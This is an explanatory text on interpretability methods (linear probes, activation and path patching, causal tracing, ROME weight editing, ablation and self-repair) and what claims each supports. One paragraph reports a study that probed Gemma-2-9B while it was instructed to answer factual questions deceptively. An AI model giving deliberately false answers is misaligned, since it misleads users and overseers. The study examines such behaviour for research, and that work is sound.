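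### Recent experiments on decodability and use

Strings of nested brackets make a convenient test because researchers know exactly what a correct solution requires. In "([{}])", each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, known as the top of the stack. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on such strings. They looked for the top of the stack, the depth (the number of open brackets) and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure.

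A linear probe identified the top of the stack perfectly. Depth and distance were only partly decodable, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 between predicted and true values. On harder versions of the task, blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. Deleting the probe's direction for depth had no effect. In the basic model, deleting a two-dimensional subspace for distance also had no effect, while deleting two random dimensions lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses only the top of the stack.

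The paper's appendix gives reasons to doubt this. The distance probe fitted the data worse than always guessing the average would have, so calling distance "decodable" overstates the result. More importantly, the paper tested the top of the stack by blocking an attention connection, but tested the other variables by deleting directions. Deleting the top-of-stack direction from the activations also had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. Since the model can't choose the right bracket without information about the top of the stack, a null result from deleting a direction doesn't prove that a model doesn't use a variable. Removing probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys reduced attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. Those directions apparently help the attention head attend to the correct bracket, although deleting them from the residual stream has little effect.

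The same researchers ran a small study of subject-verb agreement, with up to three attractors per sentence. A probe decoded the subject's number with at least 99 per cent accuracy, and blocking attention from the verb's position to the subject reduced the model's accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, information also travelled through the other layer, so they had to block both routes.

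Activations can also affect a model's answer when a probe recovers little from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects. This kind of model splits an image into patches, each with its own stream of activations, and produces its answer from an extra token, CLS. Huang and Chang ran the model on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed, then copied the remaining object's activation from the first run into the second. In the middle layers this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes recovered the count poorly from object patches.

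In the final layers the pattern reversed. Probes read the count from object patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping those patches no longer affected the answer, so they behaved like b in the two-number example. Probes on the CLS token reached 90 per cent accuracy in the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only near the end. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still adding information to CLS in the middle layers and has stopped drawing on the object patches by the final ones. They tested one trained model on 20 pairs of images. They also trained the probes on only 750 images, with activations of 768 numbers, so the weak middle-layer scores may partly reflect a shortage of data.

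A probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, even when the probe's direction as a whole affects behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model with nine billion parameters, while it was under instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. If the activation is h, feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and the probe has weights w, then

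w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

A feature can therefore line up closely with the probe and contribute nothing, because its strength is usually zero. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by their alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in them. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists. They then deleted various sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False":

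| What they deleted | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| The 16 features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| 16 features that ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and typical strength together | 17.6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Deleting the probe's entire direction switched 18.1 per cent of answers. The title is therefore broader than the finding. This probe picked out a direction that influences behaviour, but alignment alone didn't identify the features responsible. The deletions also didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

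During training, information can become readable to a probe long before it affects the model's answers. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six Pythia models at eight points in training and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Probes reached at least 0.99 at every model size by step 1,000. The AUROC of the largest model's own answers rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training, and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

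Xun also pushed the activations along the probe's direction. The push had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, made the answers worse in four, and improved them in one. The subtitle refers to representations becoming readable "before they become causal", but in these tests they almost never became causal. The push was small and applied at a single site, and in the two largest models the measurement noise was about twice the largest effect seen anywhere. The gap between the probes and the model's own answers is more convincing evidence that the model wasn't using readable information.

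### How Othello researchers strengthened a probe claim

Work on Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned the game from lists of moves, shows how researchers can go from claiming that information is decodable to claiming that the model uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the original experiments, in which probes recovered the board state from the activations. The probes were nonlinear, so the probes themselves, rather than the model, may have computed the board from the moves. The researchers then changed the activations to match a different board, for instance one with a single disc flipped. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

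This is much better evidence that the model uses the information than a drop in performance would be. General damage to the activations might make the model's moves illegal, but it would be unlikely to make them fit a different board. The edit worked best when applied to several layers. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), editing one layer had a weaker effect because unedited information about the real board reached later layers from earlier positions.

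Later researchers found that linear probes work too, provided the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". To get from "mine" to "black", a probe also has to take account of whose turn it is, and a linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which can't combine the two facts in the required way. In Garg's re-analysis, a classifier that tracked who had placed each disc but ignored flips identified the state of a square with an accuracy of 0.80. The linear black/white probe scored only 0.74, so it gave no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear mine/yours probe scored 0.99 and recovered 92 per cent of the headroom.

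*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that editing along these linear directions also changes the model's moves, and that linear board representations appear even in models with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on the game and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. This extends the finding to more models, but the accuracy by itself doesn't add evidence that the models use the board representation.

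How the model was trained limits the claim. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work on a version trained on championship games instead of randomly generated ones. That version could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The paper's own experiments use the version trained on random games and show that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of rule violation. The paper describes legality as "linearly decodable", which its evidence supports, and leaves causal claims to future work.

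### Which sentences a probe supports

For the subject's number at layer 8, a successful probe supports some common sentences and not others:

| Sentence | Does a probe alone support it? |
|---|---|
| "Number is linearly decodable from layer 8" | Yes, for sentences like those in the test |
| "Number is easier to decode at layer 8 than at layer 3" | Yes, if the probes, data and controls are the same |
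| "Layer 8 contains more about number than the words alone give away" | Only if the probe beats a classifier trained on the words |
| "The model may use number at layer 8" | Yes, as a hypothesis |
| "The model uses number at layer 8 to choose the verb" | No, this needs an intervention |
| "Changing number at layer 8 would change the verb" | No, this needs an intervention |

An unsuccessful probe does not show that the information is absent. In Othello, the poor linear score for black and white might have suggested that the model has no accurate representation of the board, but probing the same activations with different labels gave almost perfect results. A failed probe can support the claim "this probe did not find number at layer 8", but not "layer 8 contains no information about number".

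The argument for treating linear decodability as some evidence that a model uses the information is that attention heads and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, much as a linear probe does. The next layer could therefore read information that a linear probe can find, whereas the model might need several more steps to recover information that only a large nonlinear probe can extract.

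Some evidence also suggests that training responds to the directions that probes find. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how strongly small changes along such directions would affect a model's next-word predictions. They followed 12 linguistic properties through the training of two Pythia models. After the earliest steps, directions for real properties usually had more influence than directions from control probes with random labels. This influence first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the properties in one model and nine in the other.

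In the two-number example, this measurement would distinguish a from b, since small changes in b have no effect on the output. But it concerns prediction in general rather than any particular behaviour, and sensitivity to small changes is an imperfect guide to the effect of deleting a feature. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, deleting the features with the highest sensitivity switched only 5.4 per cent of answers.

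A successful probe is stronger evidence that a model uses a property if the probe would probably have failed otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher is 50 per cent confident that a model uses a property, and that a probe would succeed 95 per cent of the time if it does. If the input makes the property so obvious that the probe would succeed 80 per cent of the time even if the model didn't use it, success raises the researcher's confidence to only 54 per cent. If the probe would succeed just 20 per cent of the time when the model didn't use the property, confidence rises to 83 per cent. Probing for the user's age in a conversation written to reveal it is closer to the first case. Probing for the flipped discs in Othello is closer to the second, because the list of moves doesn't state them and the model has to work them out.

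## What does activation patching show?

Activation patching is much better than probing for testing whether later layers use the information in an activation. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. The right answer is "Mary", who receives the drink, and the task is called indirect object identification.

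### Patching one head at a time

The score in these experiments compares the two names:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Over 100,000 such sentences the average was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

For each sentence, Wang and colleagues made a second one with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence no longer has a single plausible answer. They then measured each head as follows:

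1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run the Mary sentence again, but replace one head's output at the last word with its output from the Alice sentence.
3. Hold every other head at its saved value from the Mary sentence, so that the patched head can affect the logits only directly and not by way of other heads.
4. Record how far the logit difference moves, and average over more than 200 pairs.

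Wang and colleagues call this path patching. Ordinary activation patching leaves out the third step and lets later heads react to the change.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the score a lot. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two normally work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues then patched the routes from earlier heads into these heads, and repeated this step back towards the start of the sentence. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups.

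In their account, "duplicate token heads" at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated. "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) carry this information to the last word, where it makes the "name mover heads" (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend less to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the 26 heads with average values, the heads kept 87 per cent of the logit difference, though such figures depend on how researchers remove the rest of the model.

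The score compares only the two names, so a head that raised "Mary" and "John" equally, perhaps because it detects that a name should come next, would score zero however much the model relied on it. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49 per cent. On another set of prompts, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that the model completed the sentence correctly 79.7 per cent of the time. The patching results therefore explain how the model chooses between the two names, which is only part of how it comes to write "Mary".

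The choice of second sentence affects the result as much as the choice of score does. If a head produces the same output on both sentences, swapping that output changes nothing. The Alice sentence has the same grammar as the Mary sentence, so the experiment can't find heads that only track grammar.

### From "matters for the task" to "moves names"

The drop in the score after patching head 9.9 shows that the head's output favors "Mary" over "John", but not how it does so. The head might copy whichever name it attends to, or it might lower the logit of a name that has appeared twice.

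Wang and colleagues based the name "name mover" on tests other than the patching experiment. The three heads attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more their output favoured that name (a correlation above 0.81). The researchers also passed the activation at a name through each head's weights, as if the head were attending to nothing else. The same name was among the top five predictions in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. These results are good evidence that the heads copy names.

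Patching can reveal what a head's output contains if researchers choose the source sentences to separate the possibilities. The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name is repeated ("avoid John") or where it stood ("avoid the second name"). Wang and colleagues patched these heads from sentences that changed one kind of information and kept the other. With random names in the original positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original subject but the positions of the two names swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". All six combinations roughly fitted

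logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 for the original information and −1 for the reverse, and a random name counts as 0. "These heads carry information about position, and it affects the answer more than the name does" is therefore a reasonable statement. A single patch from the Alice sentence could not have supported it, because that sentence changes both at once.

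There is less evidence for the other labels. Wang and colleagues write that they did not have time for some checks on the duplicate token heads. They also found "induction heads", which other researchers had already described as continuing repeated patterns. Here the heads seemed to supply position information, by a mechanism that Wang and colleagues did not investigate. Readers can't tell from a diagram of the 26 heads that "name mover" is a tested description and "duplicate token head" is partly a hypothesis.

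Later papers also simplify the result. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes the name movers as "responsible for getting the right answer". This is a fair description of the unaltered model, but it would be wrong to read "responsible" as meaning that the model would fail without them. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over.

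### Which run receives the patch

In the experiment above, the researcher puts a value from the corrupted sentence (the one with unrelated names) into a run on the clean sentence to see whether this breaks the answer ("noising"). Researchers can also do the reverse, putting a clean value into a corrupted run to see whether this restores the answer ("denoising"). According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), noising finds activations that are necessary for the behaviour, and denoising finds activations that are sufficient to restore it.

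The two can give opposite results for the same component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains this with logic gates. Suppose two heads feed into the answer, and a researcher patches only one of them:

| How the heads combine | Clean value into corrupted run | Corrupted value into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough (OR) | Restores the answer | Changes nothing, since the other head still works |
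| Both heads are needed (AND) | Changes nothing, since the other head is still corrupted | Breaks the answer |

A researcher using only noising would miss both heads in the first row, and one using only denoising would miss both in the second. So a null result from only one of these methods doesn't justify writing that a head "plays no role".

"Necessary" and "sufficient" can also mislead when the patch works. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers during training, offers denoising to users who want to know "which components alone flip the call". But the patched value is sufficient only in combination with the rest of the network, which is still running on a sentence that usually shares most of its words with the clean one.

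The word "necessary" is also too strong for path patching results. Wang and colleagues held all the other heads fixed, so the backup heads could not compensate for a patched name mover. The drop in the score measures what the head normally contributes, but the model could still find the answer without that head.

### When a patch opens a new route

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a head or a layer, because a whole layer carries many kinds of information at once. They pick a direction v of length 1 in the activation space and copy only the position along it:

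new activation = old activation + (p − q) · v

where p is the source activation's position along v and q is the old activation's position. One method for finding v, distributed alignment search, trains the direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. The search is rewarded only for its effect on the output, so it may find a direction that has the effect without being one that the model normally uses.

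Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (h₁, h₂). The first is +1 for one value of the concept and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0 on real inputs. The information about the concept that the model actually uses bypasses this component.

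A researcher now patches from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal. The direction has to have length 1, so v = (1, 1)/√2. The source lies at 1/√2 along it and the old activation at −1/√2, so p − q = √2, and

new activation = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number has gone from 0 to 1, and the output changes. The patch took a difference in h₁ and wrote part of it into h₂, which creates an activation that the model never produces by itself. It looks as if the researcher has found where the model keeps the concept, but patching h₁ alone or copying the whole activation gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the output. Patching h₂ alone has no effect either, since h₂ is 0 in both runs.

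Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the Mary and John task. The position information passes through the residual stream after layer 8, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. The MLP in layer 8 sits on that path but seems to contribute little. It has plenty of room for numbers like h₁, because it computes 3,072 numbers and then reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream, and tested both on sentences with new names and wording:

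| What they patched at the last word | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
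| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model favoured the wrong name on average after patching. The residual-stream direction passes every check. It is also close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 is identical, and random directions would give about 0.03). The S-inhibition heads are the ones that write to it. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the entire MLP shifts the model slightly towards the right answer.

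### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these results as facts about how networks spread information over many numbers.

Their best argument uses a three-number network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. For an input x, the activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network uses h₃ to produce its output, x, because h₂ is always 0. Patching h₃ from input 5 into input 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ instead gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 5, but the increase comes through h₂.

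Makelov and colleagues' test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues applied it to h₃, the direction that the network uses. Patching with only the connected part of h₃, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a correct explanation. The same calculation for the diagonal, which is the wrong direction, gives a slightly better result of 2.6. However, if the connected part is stretched back to length 1, as the patching formula requires, both directions give 5. Either way, the test can't separate the right direction from the wrong one in this network.

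Wu and colleagues also object to the score because the logit difference can drop by about half without changing the model's answer, as it would if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025. When they reproduced the experiment, patching the residual stream switched 70 per cent of answers and patching the MLP switched 4 per cent, which they treat as a failure to find anything in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Four heads write the position signal and three others are its main readers, so one component could make a real contribution without switching any answers alone.

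Wu and colleagues' criticism of the test is correct, and the effect of removing the disconnected part should count as a warning sign at most. But they agree that the MLP carries hardly any position information, so a direction that reduces the logit difference by 46.7 per cent still needs explaining. Makelov and colleagues also ran a more convincing experiment. They ran an MLP with random weights beside the real one, searched for a direction in it, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This worked even better than the original direction. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the success must come from the MLP's place in the network and from the search.

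The remaining alternative is that the MLP might contain two genuine position signals that normally cancel, and a patch along one of them would upset the balance. Makelov and colleagues accept that their data can't exclude this, but they consider it unlikely because every MLP on the path would probably need such a pair. That seems right, although it is an argument from plausibility. The surviving claim is that a successful patch along a direction found by search does not show that the unpatched model uses that direction, which is narrower than "patching directions produces illusions". Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw the same lesson from the case in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

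In their reply, Wu and colleagues also searched for the position signal in each layer-8 head separately and could not switch any answers. Even together, heads 8.6 and 8.10, two of the S-inhibition heads, switched fewer than 20 per cent of answers. Switching the model's answer is a harder test than lowering a score, so these results don't contradict Wang and colleagues. Given these results, though, each head is better described as contributing to the position signal than as carrying it.

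### Does a layer store a fact?

Saying that a model "stores" a fact is a stronger claim than any about heads, because it concerns the model's parameters, while patching changes activations. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to connect the two. They started with causal tracing, a form of patching that uses three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings for "The Space Needle", and the model usually stops giving the right answer. The third run repeats the second with one activation restored to its value from the first.

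Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Because this is denoising, it shows which activations can repair the answer when the rest of the run is damaged. A fair summary is that middle-layer MLP outputs at the subject help the model recall these facts.

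To get from there to storage, Meng and colleagues edited the weights. An MLP's second weight matrix W turns one list of numbers, the key, into another, the value. They took the key k that the model produces for a subject and searched for a value v that would make it give a new answer. Then they changed the matrix:

new W = W + (v − Wk) · uᵀ / (uᵀk)

The list u depends on k and on how keys usually vary, and is meant to keep the edit from changing answers about other subjects. After GPT-2 XL was edited with this method, called ROME, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the original answer was more probable than the new one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. When Meng and colleagues edited the model to place Pierre Curie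 in medicine, its text credited Curie with the first vaccine but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy.

Edits also generalised best in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the largest average effects. Meng and colleagues concluded that they had an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, whatever W was, so the edit would produce the chosen value even if the old matrix held nothing about the Space Needle. The edit's success shows that later layers respond to that value at that position, which is a discovery about how the model recalls facts, but it doesn't show that the old fact was in the matrix.

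### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection between tracing and editing fact by fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better in a layer with a large tracing effect for that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. In layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

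They also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success. The tracing effect explained 1.6 per cent by itself, and adding it to the choice of layer explained only 0.1 percentage points more. This is compatible with the match that Meng and colleagues reported, which was between averages over many facts. An average can show that middle layers are good places to edit even if tracing doesn't help to choose where to edit a particular fact.

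One weakness of this result is that ROME edits scored above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues partly addressed this by testing other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Tracing still never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation. The high scores are also a problem for the storage claim, because an edit that works in almost every layer can't show that the fact was stored in any one of them.

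Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and editing answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, and editing shows where a change to the weights can override that fact. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If that is true, there is good support for the claim that a particular layer can store a fact, but still not for the claim that it does.

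Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for edits that work in the wrong place. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME edits by changing activations along a single direction, and almost all of the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. An edit may therefore open a new route, as the diagonal patch did. Wu and colleagues criticise a related experiment in the same paper for training and testing each direction on one pair of facts, but that criticism doesn't apply to the comparison with ROME.

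Researchers have continued to use both methods. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model without attention, and measured how well edits worked in three kinds of weight matrix across the layers, which is the more direct way to find a good place to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used causal tracing on a two-layer model to check the assumptions behind ROME, found higher scores for the first MLP, and edited that one. Given Hase and colleagues' results, a high tracing score is a weak reason to expect an edit to work better there.

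### What a paper can write after patching

The safest sentence describes the change and its result: "Replacing the output of head 9.9 with its output from a sentence with other names lowers the model's preference for Mary over John on these prompts." A paper can shorten this to "head 9.9 affects the choice between the two names" without losing much. Joshi and colleagues set a similar limit on claims about a model's refusals. They write that a successful intervention supports "intervening here changes refusal under tested conditions" but not calling the component "the refusal mechanism".

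The claim "Head 9.9 moves names" also needs evidence about what the head attends to and what it writes. "The model uses this direction to track position" needs a check that patching the whole component has a similar effect, and preferably evidence of which parts of the model write to the direction and which read from it. "Layer 17 stores this fact" needs evidence that the fact was in that layer's weights before they were edited, which a successful edit can't provide. Showing that a set of heads is the only circuit for a task is a separate problem.

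The qualifier "on these prompts" is also needed because a model may behave differently on other prompts. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should confuse it. When they put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John did no harm. This supports their account. But the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the account hadn't covered because none of the original sentences repeated that name.

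## What does ablation show?

A researcher who ablates a component must replace its output with another value, because later layers use that output in their computation. The three usual replacements are zero (zero ablation), the component's average output over many inputs (mean ablation), and its output on a different input (resample ablation). Resample ablation is the same operation as patching from a corrupted sentence.

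### What each replacement removes

In an invented example, one number in a head's output is 5 after a plural subject and 3 after a singular one. It therefore consists of a constant, 4, plus or minus 1 for grammatical number. On "The keys to the cabinet", the three ablations have different effects:

| Ablation | New value | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | The constant, with no information about number |
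| Resample, from a singular sentence | 3 | The constant, with the wrong number |
| Zero | 0 | Neither, and a value that never occurs on real inputs |

Mean ablation tests whether the model relies on this head's information about number, and resampling tests whether the wrong information causes errors. Zero ablation tests whether the model relies on anything the head writes, including a constant that may be unrelated to number.

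Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale:

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the component's values on two contrasting inputs, and Δ is the other input's value minus the original input's. A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses it. In the example, m is 4 and Δ is 3 − 5 = −2, so mean ablation gives a dose of 0, resampling gives −1, and zero ablation gives −4. If later layers respond in proportion to the dose, zero ablation acts like a greatly exaggerated "singular" signal rather than deleting "plural". On a singular sentence, the same ablation gives a dose of +4, which strengthens the correct signal, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head matters only for plurals.

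*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports a real case of this kind. Pythia-2.8B had to complete sentences such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of", with three possible sports. Mean ablation of the whole model reduced its accuracy to about 33 per cent, the same as guessing. Resampling activations from sentences about players of other sports reduced it to 0, because those activations carried a wrong answer.

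Mean ablation has problems too. The average may be a value that the model never produces, like the 4 in the example, and averaging removes any variation that the model needs for other purposes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses these problems but still uses mean ablation. It acknowledges that a stricter resampling test was much harder to satisfy.

### When removing a component changes nothing

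Suppose a network's output is y = max(a, b), and that on some input both components equal 1:

| Removed | y |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| a | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| a and b | 0 |

When either of two components, a or b, is enough to produce the output y, as with the OR gate in patching, removing one at a time changes nothing, even though y depends entirely on the pair. This result supports "removing a alone does not change y", but not "the network does not use a". Removing components in combination would reveal the dependence, but the number of combinations grows quickly with their size. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.

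*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well ablation finds eight backup heads in the Mary and John task. When it ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When it ranked them by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed, the figure was 94 per cent.

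In the max example, ablating a leaves b unchanged, but in language models other components often change their output after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla and 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they resample the layer's output and let later layers respond.

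In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. If a layer there adds 1.0 to the logit, removing it lowers the logit by only about 0.3, so a ranking by ablation would understate the layer's importance. McGrath and colleagues warn that important components may be the most likely to withstand ablation.

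*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found self-repair even when heads stayed active, with their weights rounded to four bits, instead of being removed completely. When ten heads that retrieve earlier text were ablated in GPT-2 XL, other components restored 0.97 logits. About half of this (0.51) came from components outside a known group of heads that suppress copying.

The terms "backup" and "self-repair" suggest components that wait until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues dispute this. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the dose to these neurons in steps. A component that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line:

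contribution = constant + slope × dose

Of 81 later components, 68 showed a clear change in their contribution to the right answer as the signal weakened, and 52 of those contributed more. Lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two others reasonably well. If these findings hold, the components already respond to the signal in the intact model, and ablation only makes the response visible.

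Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of question, on components selected for weights that promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. They report that Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism, and their own results seem too narrow to overturn that. The results are still a good reason to avoid writing that a head "takes over" when the experiment compared only the intact model with the ablated one, and to write instead that it "contributes more after the ablation", which is accurate on either theory.

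### When removing a component damages everything

A drop in performance after ablation is not evidence that the removed component has a specific role. Removing a head may disrupt subject-verb agreement because the head tracks grammatical number, or because later layers need its output to work properly on any task.

A common control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this control into their measure of a circuit's importance:

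necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

The random set matches the circuit in the type as well as the number of its components. Type matters because an MLP block contributes far more to a model's output than a single attention head. MLP blocks make up about 4 per cent of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41 per cent of a circuit, so a random set chosen without regard to type would consist almost entirely of heads.

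Circuits usually do better than random sets of connections in such a test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that median accuracy on the Mary and John task was 0.52 after cutting a circuit's connections and 0.98 after cutting the same number of random connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits did better than each of 100 random sets of the same size. Many random connections probably do little on any task, so these comparisons show that a circuit matters but not what it matters for.

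Testing the model on other tasks after removing a circuit is more informative. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models, including addition, Boolean logic and the Mary and John task. They then removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. When the circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a different circuit-finding method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text.

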